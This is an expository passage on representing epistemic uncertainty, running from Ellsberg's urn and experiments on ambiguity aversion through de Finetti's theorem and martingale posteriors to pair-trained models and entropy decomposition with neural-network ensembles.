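In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin posed the problem using tennis matches instead of coins. In their example, Miss Julie is considering bets on three matches. She knows a great deal about the players in match A, including their earlier results and physical condition, and expects a very even match that luck will decide. She knows nothing about the players in match B. In match C, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, so everyone expects a one-sided match, but she does not know which is which.

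If Miss Julie must give a probability that a particular player wins, she will say 1/2 for every match. Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought she could still reasonably treat the bets differently. They proposed that she consider every probability that is reasonably reliable given her information, and choose the bet with the highest minimum expected result across those probabilities.

Match C differs from the beans and urns because Miss Julie knows more about it than about match B, having learned that it will be one-sided, yet her candidate probabilities are further apart, at nearly 0 and nearly 1. Match A resembles the tested coin, match B the untested one, and match C the word "kichwa" for someone who knows no Swahili. A single number for how much she knows would be higher for match C than for match B, but judging by the variance of her candidate probabilities, match C would rank as the one she knows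 less about.

In 2005 the philosopher James Joyce drew a related distinction between the balance, weight and *specificity* of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates specificity with a coin. Evidence that the coin's bias towards heads is 2/3 is specific, while evidence that the bias is between 2/3 and 1 is unspecific, however much of it there is. Joyce connected weight with how little a probability moves when new evidence arrives, which others call resilience, and specificity with the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. The complaint that "one number is not enough" is therefore imprecise, because different authors have different missing numbers in mind.

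### Ellsberg's urn

All these cases rely on the intuition that the two states of knowledge differ, but Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that no single probability function can explain. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet below pays 1 if the marble has a winning colour.

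| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. In both choices they take the bet with known odds. Economists call unknown odds *ambiguous* and call the dislike of them *ambiguity aversion*.

Suppose a person with these preferences maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible results. Let r, b and y be the person's probabilities for red, blue and yellow. A bet's expected utility rises with its probability of winning, so preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. No numbers satisfy both conditions. Every bet has the same prize and the same result for losing, so the contradiction holds however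 the person values money, and ordinary caution about risk cannot explain the pattern.

A single probability function can explain either preference on its own, but not both together. For example, someone who suspects there are only 20 blue marbles should choose I over II, but should then also choose III over IV.

The proof also applies to Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent may hold a second-order distribution over the number of blue marbles, but if it averages over that distribution before choosing, it has only one value each for r, b and y. The common preferences therefore conflict with the averaging step itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Katie Steele infers that if people had exact probabilities and merely found them hard to identify by introspection, some probability function would still fit their choices. Since none does, anyone who defends the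 choices as rational by appealing to imprecise beliefs must hold that the beliefs really are imprecise.

This pattern violates the *sure-thing principle*, which is part of Savage's axioms for rational choice. Bets I and II both pay nothing if the marble is yellow, and bets III and IV are the same bets with a prize for yellow added. Under the principle, a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so a person who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. A defender of the common preferences can answer that the added prize matters because it combines with the prize for blue to give bet IV known odds. Ellsberg described this behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" and thought many reasonable people had no wish to conform to Savage's axioms.

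### Choosing without averaging away the doubt

In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a model in which a second-order distribution can affect even a single bet. It is usually called the smooth ambiguity model. For each candidate distribution p, the agent works out the bet's expected utility. It then transforms each of these values with a function φ, and only afterwards averages them, using its second-order distribution μ:

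V = ∫ φ( expected utility of the bet under p ) dμ(p).

If φ is a straight line, the order of the steps doesn't matter, and V ranks bets the same way as ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, like a square root, a candidate with below-average expected utility lowers V more than one equally far above the average raises it. The agent then prefers a bet whose expected utility is the same under every candidate to one with the same average whose expected utility varies between candidates.

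Suppose a bet pays 1 on heads, and let φ(x) = √x. For the untested coin, the average of √θ over all biases is 2/3. A coin of known bias c has value √c, so the untested coin is as attractive as a coin known to land heads with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. The same calculation applies to all four states of knowledge that lead to a report of 1/2. For "kichwa", the bet pays 1 if the word means "head".

| State of knowledge | Equivalent known chance, φ straight | Equivalent known chance, φ a square root |
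|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Tested coin | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Untested coin | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| "Kichwa" | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The model also reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose the agent regards every share of blue marbles from 0 to 2/3 as equally likely. With the square root, bet II is worth the same to the agent as a known chance of about 0.296, which is less than the 1/3 chance in bet I. Bet III is worth the same as a known chance of about 0.652, which is less than the 2/3 chance in bet IV.

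The model usefully separates what an agent believes (μ) from how much it dislikes not knowing the odds (φ), so two people with the same beliefs about the urn can choose differently. If a learner reports only the mean of μ, a user with a straight φ can still decide on a single bet, but a user with a curved φ cannot, because four rows with the same mean have different values in the right-hand column. The model leaves open which φ anyone ought to have.

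### Prices for four urns

If people choose this way, they should treat known second-order probabilities differently from ordinary ones. In 2007 the economist Yoram Halevy tested this with four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black. Urn 1 held five of each. Halevy told participants nothing about the mix in urn 2. For urn 3, a random draw set the number of red balls, with every number from 0 to 10 equally likely. For urn 4, a random draw made the balls either all red or all black. Participants chose a colour to bet on for each urn and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet.

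The chance of winning is 1/2 for urns 1, 3 and 4. Urns 3 and 4 are *two-stage lotteries*, in which one random draw sets the odds for another. A person who *reduces* them multiplies out the stages and treats the result as a simple chance of 1/2, so they should ask the same price for all three urns. Halevy had in effect built physical versions of the fair coin, the untested coin and "kichwa", with the second-order distribution announced in advance.

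The results for all 142 participants, from two rounds with different prizes, were strikingly lopsided.

| | Same price for urns 1 and 2 | Different prices for urns 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the two-stage lotteries | 22 | 1 |
| Did not reduce them | 6 | 113 |

If the two habits were unrelated, the top left cell would be expected to contain between four and five people, but it contains 22. Almost everyone who treated unknown odds differently also treated announced two-stage odds differently. People may imagine the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery and then fail to average over it, much as in the smooth model. Another possibility is that they find two-stage probabilities hard to work out, so what looks like a considered attitude to missing knowledge is partly difficulty with arithmetic.

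Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Lætitia Placido returned to the question in 2015 and found a much weaker link. Their participants also valued two-stage lotteries differently from the equivalent simple ones, but many of those who did reduce them to simple lotteries still treated unknown odds differently from known odds. This counts against explaining ambiguity aversion entirely by a failure to multiply probabilities. It is also a difficulty for any account that represents not knowing the odds by a second-order distribution, since some people evidently react differently to an urn with unstated odds than to one whose odds are drawn with announced probabilities.

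The prevalence of ambiguity aversion is also uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Ellsberg's pattern a robust finding in many experiments, though far from universal. It cites studies by Ken Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) that suggest the pattern is rarer than researchers usually assume. Both groups varied the known chance of red to find when a participant became indifferent between red and an unknown colour. This method matters because, with exactly 30 red marbles, someone who thinks red and blue equally likely has no other reason to prefer either, so even a slight distaste for the unknown decides the choice. Binmore's group found that treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted behaviour better than the rival rules did, and that ambiguity aversion was a secondary effect. In Voorhoeve's study, participants who chose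 consistently were much more likely to be neutral towards ambiguity.

### Suspicion, habit and reason

None of these results shows that a learner *should* treat well-founded and poorly founded probabilities differently in a single bet, because a preference can be common without being rational. Several explanations of Ellsberg's pattern also don't assume that people have a special attitude to unknown odds.

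Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people follow a rule of thumb from ordinary life, that someone who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. If you think the experimenter may have filled the urn to make you lose, you expect few blue marbles when you consider bet II, which wins on blue, and many when you consider bet III, which loses on blue. Choosing I over II and IV over III then maximises your expected winnings in each choice. The proof of inconsistency assumed the same value of b for both choices, but a suspicious person has a different value for each because the offer itself is evidence about the urn.

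Halevy let participants pick their own winning colour, which removes most of the grounds for suspicion, because an experimenter who fills the urn first cannot know which colour to leave out. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already noticed in 1961 that this choice also removes the unknown odds. A participant can toss a fair coin and bet on blue if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then half the share of blue plus half the share of yellow, which is exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. A person who would pay extra for bet I over a free choice between blue and yellow is therefore paying for a known 1/3 chance that they could get by tossing a coin.

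Habits formed in repeated bets could also explain the dislike. If you must bet on heads twice with the same coin, a fair coin gives you two wins with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/4. With the untested coin, each of these results has probability 1/3. The average winnings are the same, but the untested coin makes the extreme results more likely, so anyone with an ordinary dislike of risk should prefer the fair one. This preference is rational and needs no φ. By Savage's standards, it becomes a mistake only when people carry it over to a single bet. The philosopher Adam Elga raises a different objection, a betting argument about agents whose probabilities are imprecise.

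An experiment that Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus reported in 2022, with a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans, is the hardest result for anyone who wants to treat these preferences as a guide to rationality. Participants could bet that two balls drawn from an urn would match in colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)². This is lowest, at 1/2, when the colours are evenly split, so an urn with an unknown mix can never be worse than an urn known to be half red. Even so, 55 per cent of the participants preferred known odds to an unknown urn that gave them a better chance. Jabarian and Lazarus concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause. Suspicion that the urn was rigged cannot justify the choice either, because no mix of colours makes the chance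 of a match less than 1/2.

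## What one distribution over many outcomes can carry

The chance of winning the bet on two matching balls depends on more than the average share of red. If that average is 1/2, the chance is 1/2 plus twice the variance of the share, so anyone who knows the chance can work out the variance.

The most serious objection to the claim that a single distribution cannot express epistemic uncertainty is based on the *joint predictive distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of several outcomes. It is still one probability distribution, so a Bayesian can accept that reporting one probability per toss loses information and still deny that a learner needs anything beyond ordinary probabilities.

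### Two tosses instead of one

The table gives the joint probabilities for two tosses of the same coin. In the last row, someone knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which, much like the person guessing at "kichwa".

| State of knowledge | Heads on any one toss | Two heads | One of each | Heads, after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
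| Tested coin | 0.500 | 0.252 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Untested coin | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Two heads or two tails | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Since the probability of two heads is the average of θ², where θ is the coin's bias, any belief about the bias satisfies

variance of θ = P(two heads) − P(heads)².

The second toss depends on the first because the first changes what the learner knows about the coin, even though the coin itself stays the same. Jaynes gives a similar example in *Probability Theory* (1995). If many urns have identical but unknown contents, a draw from one is evidence about what they all contain, although it has no physical effect on the others.

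Longer sequences give more detail about the distribution over θ. The probability of k heads in a row is the average of θᵏ, which is the kth moment of that distribution. The probabilities of other sequences follow from these moments. For example, the probability of two heads and then a tail is the average of θ²(1 − θ), which is the second moment minus the third. A joint distribution over k tosses therefore determines the first k moments but generally not the higher ones.

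For example, suppose a factory has two moulds, one making coins that land heads with probability about 0.21 and the other about 0.79, and a coin is equally likely to have come from either. Every sequence of up to three tosses has the same probability for this coin as for the untested one, even though only the untested coin could be fair. The probabilities first differ at four tosses, where the chance of four heads is 0.200 for the untested coin and 0.194 for the factory coin.

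A probabilistic agent still cannot express epistemic uncertainty this way. It assumes a single bias for the coin, so it calculates the probability of two heads by squaring the probability of one, and the formula gives a variance of exactly 0. Shaker and Hüllermeier's result therefore holds for the agent they define, even if we ask it about a thousand tosses. The objection applies to the broader claim that no single distribution can carry this information.

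### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence of outcomes is *exchangeable* for a learner if its probability for any finite run of results stays the same when the results change places. Heads-heads-tails must be as probable as tails-heads-heads, for instance. As Holmes and Walker (2023), in *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales*, recount, de Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence of heads and tails is exchangeable, there is a distribution Π over biases such that

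p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dΠ(θ),

where s is the number of heads in the n results. Edwin Hewitt and Savage later extended this to other kinds of outcome. The theorem starts from probabilities for visible results and derives a second-order distribution, which nobody had to assume.

Only one distribution over the bias θ fits the joint distribution. The joint distribution gives the probability of k heads in a row for every k, and that probability is the kth moment of θ. The moments determine the average of any polynomial in θ. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like, so the moments also determine the average of every continuous function, and no two different distributions agree on all of those averages. A complete joint distribution over an endless exchangeable sequence and a second-order distribution over the bias are therefore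 two ways of writing the same beliefs.

The theorem requires an exchangeable sequence that could go on indefinitely. If you draw both balls from an urn that holds one red and one black, without putting the first one back, red-then-black and black-then-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But the probability of two reds is 0, so the variance formula gives 0 − 1/4 = −1/4, and a variance cannot be negative.

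Exchangeability is also a substantial assumption. Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for a thousand tosses. A learner that treats the tosses as exchangeable and started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias still gives heads a probability of about 1/2 on the next toss, because it assumes that order doesn't matter. Its joint distribution expresses uncertainty about the coin's bias, but not about whether the coin has a fixed bias at all.

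### Resilience as a reply to the philosophers

Philosophers call this objection an appeal to *resilience*, a term associated with Brian Skyrms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precise probabilities can reply that the weight of evidence is reflected in how little new evidence changes a probability. On this view, the weight is therefore reflected in the learner's conditional probabilities, which are part of any ordinary probability function.

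Resilience and variance are closely related here. If the probability of heads is m and the variance of the bias is V, observing one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss by V/m. This increase is 1/6 for the untested coin and 1/206 for the tested one.

However, a probability can be resilient without any evidence behind it. Peirce's prior over sequences fixes the probability of heads permanently at 1/2 before anyone has tossed the coin. A joint distribution shows how a learner would respond to evidence, but only someone who knows the prior can tell whether a small response reflects a hundred past tosses or a prior that was resilient from the start.

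The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a different objection, that resilience represents the difference between the coins but cannot justify preferring to bet on the one with known odds. Expected winnings on a single toss depend only on the probability of heads. A decision rule could favor resilient probabilities, but it would depart from orthodox decision theory as much as using sets of probabilities does. If the preference is only a habit carried over from repeated bets, failing to justify it is not a flaw in a theory.

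### Jaynes's A_p distribution

Jaynes devotes a chapter to a device that attaches resilience to a single proposition. For a proposition A, such as "the next toss lands heads", he introduces another proposition, A_p, through the rule

P(A | A_p, E) = p, whatever the other evidence E.

Accepting A_p means holding that the probability of A is p regardless of what else one learns. A learner can spread its belief over the possible values of p, and its ordinary probability for A is then the average

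P(A | E) = ∫ p f(p | E) dp,

where f is the density of its belief over the propositions A_p. For a coin known to be fair, all of the belief sits at p = 1/2. For the untested coin, f is flat. The chapter opens with a section on "memory storage for old robots", and the device does save memory: a robot that stores f can forget the individual observations that produced it and still update correctly.

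Taken literally, the rule is too strong, because if E includes the result of the toss, the probability of A becomes 0 or 1 regardless of A_p. The definition works only if E excludes evidence that settles A directly. For a coin, that leaves the results of other tosses, and A_p amounts to "the bias is p". For "kichwa", looking the word up in a dictionary would rule out any value of p strictly between 0 and 1, so only A₀ and A₁ could be consistent with all the evidence. The A_p distribution is a second-order distribution, with the "true probability" redefined as the one that further evidence of a certain kind would not change.

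### Learners that predict outcomes together

Machine-learning researchers came to joint predictions by studying decisions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that must recommend two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. One film will almost certainly appeal to the first type and will not appeal to the second, and another film does the reverse. Two milder films each appeal to one type with probability 0.73 and to the other with probability 0.5. Judged singly, the milder films are better, because each has a 0.62 chance of appealing to the user, against 0.5 for each of the others. But a user shown both milder films will dislike both about 13 per cent of the time, whereas a user shown the other pair will almost certainly like one of them. The outcomes for different films depend on each other, so joint predictions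 are useful even when no case repeats.

In another of their examples, a learner repeatedly chooses between K actions. All but one are known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The last gives a reward of 1 either every time or never, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the last action once, keep it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch to any other, which averages 0.75 per round in the long run. A learner that has only the probability of success for each action cannot tell the K actions apart, so it needs, on average, a number of rounds proportional to K to find out whether the last action always succeeds.

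Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about learners that update a stored summary as each outcome arrives and discard the raw data. Let ε be the total amount, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, by which the learner's one-step predictions fall short of ideal Bayesian predictions from now on. The summary must then contain all but at most ε nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of the information in the past data about the *joint* distribution of future outcomes, even though the learner predicts only one outcome at a time. In the coin example, a learner that had stored only "1/2" could not determine whether to move to 2/3 or to 0.505 after the next head.

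A learner that keeps learning well must therefore store something like the weight of evidence, even if nobody asks for it. The theorem does not guarantee this for a network that stops learning after training, because its later predictions need not match those of a learner still taking in data.

Writing out a full joint distribution is usually impossible, since ten images with ten possible labels each have ten billion combinations. Wen and colleagues require only that the learner can simulate outcomes from the joint distribution. Their algorithm simulates τ rounds of results for every action, draws success rates that fit the simulation and takes the action with the highest rate. They show that its average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, is at most a term that vanishes over time plus K/√(2τ) + √(2ε), where K is the number of actions and ε is now the error in the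 joint predictions. With ten actions, bringing K/√(2τ) down to 0.1 requires simulations of 5,000 rounds, though the algorithm may do far better in practice than the bound guarantees.

Researchers disagree about how much scoring joint predictions adds to comparisons of real systems. Wang and colleagues (2021), quoted by Wen and colleagues, found that scores for joint predictions followed almost entirely from scores for single ones. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found clear differences between learning methods once it scored ten outcomes together. Both findings can be right, because the value of a joint score depends on the inputs. Outcomes for unrelated inputs are nearly independent, so a joint score adds little. When inputs are related, a joint score also measures the dependence that distinguishes the coins.

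### Imagining the missing observations

One can also start from the predictions and do without a prior over hypotheses. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, trace uncertainty about a quantity such as a coin's bias to observations that nobody has made yet. Someone who had seen every toss would know the bias. They therefore fill in the missing tosses with a procedure they call *predictive resampling*:

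1. Draw an imaginary next outcome from the current predictive distribution.
2. Add it to the data as if it were real, and update the predictive distribution.
3. Repeat until the quantity of interest, such as the proportion of heads, has settled.
4. Go back to the real data and start again, many times over.

The settled values differ from run to run, and their spread is the learner's uncertainty about the quantity.

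For the coins, the update is the formula (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives from a uniform prior. Starting from the untested coin, two imaginary tosses give no heads, one head or two heads with probability 1/3 each. After n tosses, every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, so the long-run proportion of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The next-toss predictions alone therefore recover the uniform prior. Imaginary tosses that start from the tested coin's record likewise recover its interval of about 0.40 to 0.60.

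Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this works under mild conditions when the predictions come from an ordinary Bayesian model. Fong and colleagues illustrate it with ten measurements from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean is unknown. In each run, they added 1,000 imaginary measurements to the data and calculated the mean. The distribution of these means across runs came very close to the exact Bayesian answer.

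They then drop the requirement that the predictions come from a Bayesian model. Instead, they usually require a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present one. If the estimated proportion of heads is 0.6, the next imaginary toss may move it up or down, but its expected value after that toss is still 0.6. This condition helps ensure that each run settles, and it allows predictions that are not exchangeable. Fong and colleagues call the distribution of settled values the *martingale posterior*.

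The result can be no better than the rule for updating. Holmes and Walker describe the Bayesian bootstrap, which draws each imaginary observation from the data so far and adds a copy to the data. If the data consist of one head, every imaginary toss is also a head, so the uncertainty is zero after a single observation. If a network with fixed parameters always predicts 1/2 for heads, the proportion of heads settles at 1/2 in every run, for both coins, so the uncertainty is again zero, as it was for the probabilistic agent.

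A published comment, *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, questions the premise that complete data would remove all uncertainty. If a statistician keeps adding terms to a model as the data grow, so that it always has far more parameters than observations, uncertainty about the parameters can remain even in the limit. Young's hidden bit is a simpler case, because even endless observations from group 0 give no information about group 1.

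Later work has mostly widened the choice of predictor. *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (2025) updates the parameters of a familiar statistical model in small steps, much as training adjusts a network, and needs the imaginary observations to become exchangeable only in the long run. *TabMGP* (2025) takes its predictions from TabPFN, a pretrained network for data in tables. It also argues that "martingale posterior" is a misnomer, because any rule whose predictions settle produces a distribution, even if it doesn't satisfy the martingale condition. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses the approach to sort data into groups without specifying a likelihood or a prior.

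### Training on pairs of answers

Imaginary outcomes show what a learner's predictions imply, and real repeated outcomes can also show whether those implications are accurate. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as two people's labels for one image. The model predicts one answer, then predicts the other after seeing the first.

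They compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper. If the model already knows the true probabilities, seeing one answer cannot improve its prediction of the other. If it doesn't, the answer is informative and a good model will use it, which they call cheating. Let p₁(y) be the probability of answer y before peeking and p₂(y | y) its probability after seeing y given once. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is

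V(y) = p₁(y) × [p₂(y | y) − p₁(y)].

For the untested coin this is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of the bias.

A model is *calibrated* if, among the cases it treats alike, its probabilities match the average of the true ones. A calibrated model can give heads a probability of 1/2 for a group of fair coins, or for a mixture of coins biased in opposite directions that it cannot tell apart. Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if it also correctly reports how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it treats alike. Their main theorem is that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs, so a standard training loss applied to pairs rewards both.

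For a calibrated pair model, V equals the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least 95 per cent of the cases with a given V have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. For the tested coin, V is 1/412, so the bound is 0.22 on either side of 1/2. This interval is about twice as wide as the exact one because the guarantee uses only the variance. For the untested coin, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

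Pairs work because they separate the model's error from chance, while single outcomes mix the two. Suppose the true probability of an event is p, the model predicts q, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The average of (y − q)² is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where the first term is due to chance and the second to the model's error. With two independent outcomes that have the same p, the average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) is just (p − q)². Johnson and colleagues use this to correct the variance estimates of even a badly calibrated model on yes-or-no questions, given enough held-out pairs.

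They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by more than 50 people. They used the share of people who chose each label as a stand-in for its true probability. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares the uncertainty each method predicted with its actual squared error, summed over labels and averaged over images.

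| Method | Standard: predicted | Standard: actual | Harder: predicted | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all uncertainty as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its predicted uncertainty stayed the same. The networks agreed with one another on the wrong probabilities. The distance-aware pair model is designed to be less confident far from its training examples. Its predicted uncertainty closely tracked its error in both versions, and it matched the ensemble's 94.9 per cent accuracy on the standard one.

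In a second test, Johnson and colleagues used a small language model trained to make true statements about digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in training. Their confidence score was the ratio p₁(y)/p₂(y | y). For a calibrated model, the share of answers that the true process would never give is at most 1 minus the average score. The model had not learned digit 2,506. Its statement that this digit is even scored 0.53, and its statement that the digit's name has five letters scored 0.28. These scores are close to the true proportions, since five of the ten digits are even and three have five-letter names. However, "that's six" scored 0.25, when a guess made without knowing the digit would deserve 0.1. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below the theoretical limit.

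The third test used a simulated frozen lake, where a model learned routes from experts who could always see which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would have sent it across the ice at random when the patch was hidden. Filtering by the confidence score removed those routes, so the model walked around the lake.

### Outcomes that do not repeat

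All of these methods need outcomes that repeat, or that someone can imagine repeating. Having two radiologists label the same X-ray repeats only the labelling. If both tend to miss the same kind of break, a model trained on their answers may predict what radiologists will say with certainty and still be wrong about whether the bone is broken. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that paired answers may not exist for every data set, but they think collecting some for a late stage of training could be easier than changing how large models work.

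For a single election or a new kind of accident, we can only imagine the repetitions, and the answer depends on what stays fixed between them. An election's outcome would vary less if it were rerun with the same voters but different weather than if it were rerun with different candidates. Holmes and Walker note that no counterpart of de Finetti's theorem exists for most complex data. Statisticians then usually choose a prior for convenience, and Holmes and Walker doubt that the result meaningfully reflects uncertainty.

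The learner's predictions must also be consistent with each other. If a learner gives heads a probability of 0.5 and two heads in a row a probability of 0.2, the implied variance of the coin's bias is 0.2 − 0.5² = −0.05, but no state of knowledge about the bias can have a negative variance. Johnson and colleagues found that some of their image models produced negative variances until the researchers added a penalty to training. Their language model occasionally gave malformed sentences confidence scores of 10,000 or more, when the maximum should be 1.

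Large language models break exchangeability too. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions even when the order carries no information, so these models are not exact Bayesian predictors. It argues that their predictions can still stay close to Bayesian ones in total accuracy. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that martingale posteriors do not need exchangeability, though they require the predictions to converge. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies that idea to a language model's successive answers to one question. If the model's probabilities drift systematically as its own answers accumulate, the martingale condition fails, and the answers are no longer guaranteed to settle on a limit that one could read as the model's belief.

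## What a distribution over distributions adds

In a joint distribution over many tosses, a learner's uncertainty about a coin's bias is implicit in how much one result changes the prediction for the next. A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty explicitly by assigning a probability to each hypothesis. The explicit form is convenient when outcomes don't repeat, as with a single X-ray, because the agent can check how much its hypotheses' predictions differ.

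### From prior to prediction

Suppose an agent considers three rules for reading X-rays and starts with a *prior* probability of 1/3 for each. It then works out each rule's *likelihood*, the probability that the rule gave to the labels in the training data. If the likelihoods are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, multiplying them by the prior and rescaling gives *posterior* probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each rule also predicts a probability of fracture for any new X-ray.

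| | Rule A (posterior 0.5) | Rule B (0.3) | Rule C (0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-ray | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.104 |
| Unusual X-ray | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.620 |

The three predictions in a row, with their weights, form the second-order distribution for that X-ray. If a doctor needs one number, model averaging gives the one in the last column. Both rows use the same posterior over the rules, but the agent has far less doubt about the ordinary X-ray because the rules agree on it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress the value of such case-by-case estimates, since a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is for her rather than on average.

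### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to measure this doubt starts from the entropy S of the averaged prediction q. Let p_θ be one candidate distribution. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from q is

D(p_θ‖q) = Σ p_θ(y) log₂[p_θ(y)/q(y)] = −Σ p_θ(y) log₂ q(y) − S(p_θ).

Now average both sides over the second-order distribution. The average of p_θ is q, so the first term on the right becomes −Σ q(y) log₂ q(y), which is S(q). Rearranging gives

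S(q) = average of S(p_θ) + average of D(p_θ‖q).

The first part is the *expected entropy*, the uncertainty that would remain on average if the agent learned which candidate was right. Shaker and Hüllermeier use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the candidate distribution, which they use to measure epistemic uncertainty.

For the untested coin, the expected entropy is the average entropy over all biases from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits. The total is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.279 bits. For the tested coin, the posterior gives most weight to biases near 1/2, so the expected entropy is higher. It equals 1/52 + 1/53 + … + 1/102 nats, or 0.993 bits, which leaves mutual information of 0.007 bits.

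| State of knowledge | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tested coin | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Untested coin | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the agent expects to learn about the bias from one toss. By this measure, a toss of the untested coin is about 40 times as informative as a toss of the tested one. The epistemic part is about 0.001 bits for the ordinary X-ray and 0.33 bits for the unusual one.

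### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a network with millions of parameters. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting values and treat each one as a draw from the posterior. The entropy of their average prediction then estimates total uncertainty, the average of their entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference estimates the epistemic part. Training each network takes a lot of compute, so most ensembles have only five to ten members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn that such small samples tend to miss the less probable parts of the posterior.

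Dropout takes less computation. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. If it also does this during prediction, repeated runs on the same X-ray give different answers, which some researchers interpret as draws from an approximate posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, cited by Shaker and Hüllermeier, object that a posterior must depend on the training data, but researchers sometimes choose the share of units to switch off without using the data. The *Laplace approximation* fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network's parameters, so it covers only the parameters near that solution.

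Disagreement within an ensemble measures only part of the uncertainty the posterior should contain. *Position*, by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, separates *procedural* uncertainty, which comes from random starting values and the order of the examples, from *data* uncertainty, which comes from having seen this training sample instead of another. Suppose ten programs each estimate a coin's bias as the share of heads in the same two tosses, one head and one tail. All ten estimate 1/2, so they don't disagree, even though another two tosses could easily have led them all to estimate 0 or 1.

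To measure both kinds, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 training sets from a known process and trained ten networks on each. A standard ensemble of ten networks captured only the procedural part of the resulting spread. The other methods they tried, including ensembles whose members each train on resampled data, also failed to capture all of it. *Position* also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks collapsed as the networks grew larger.

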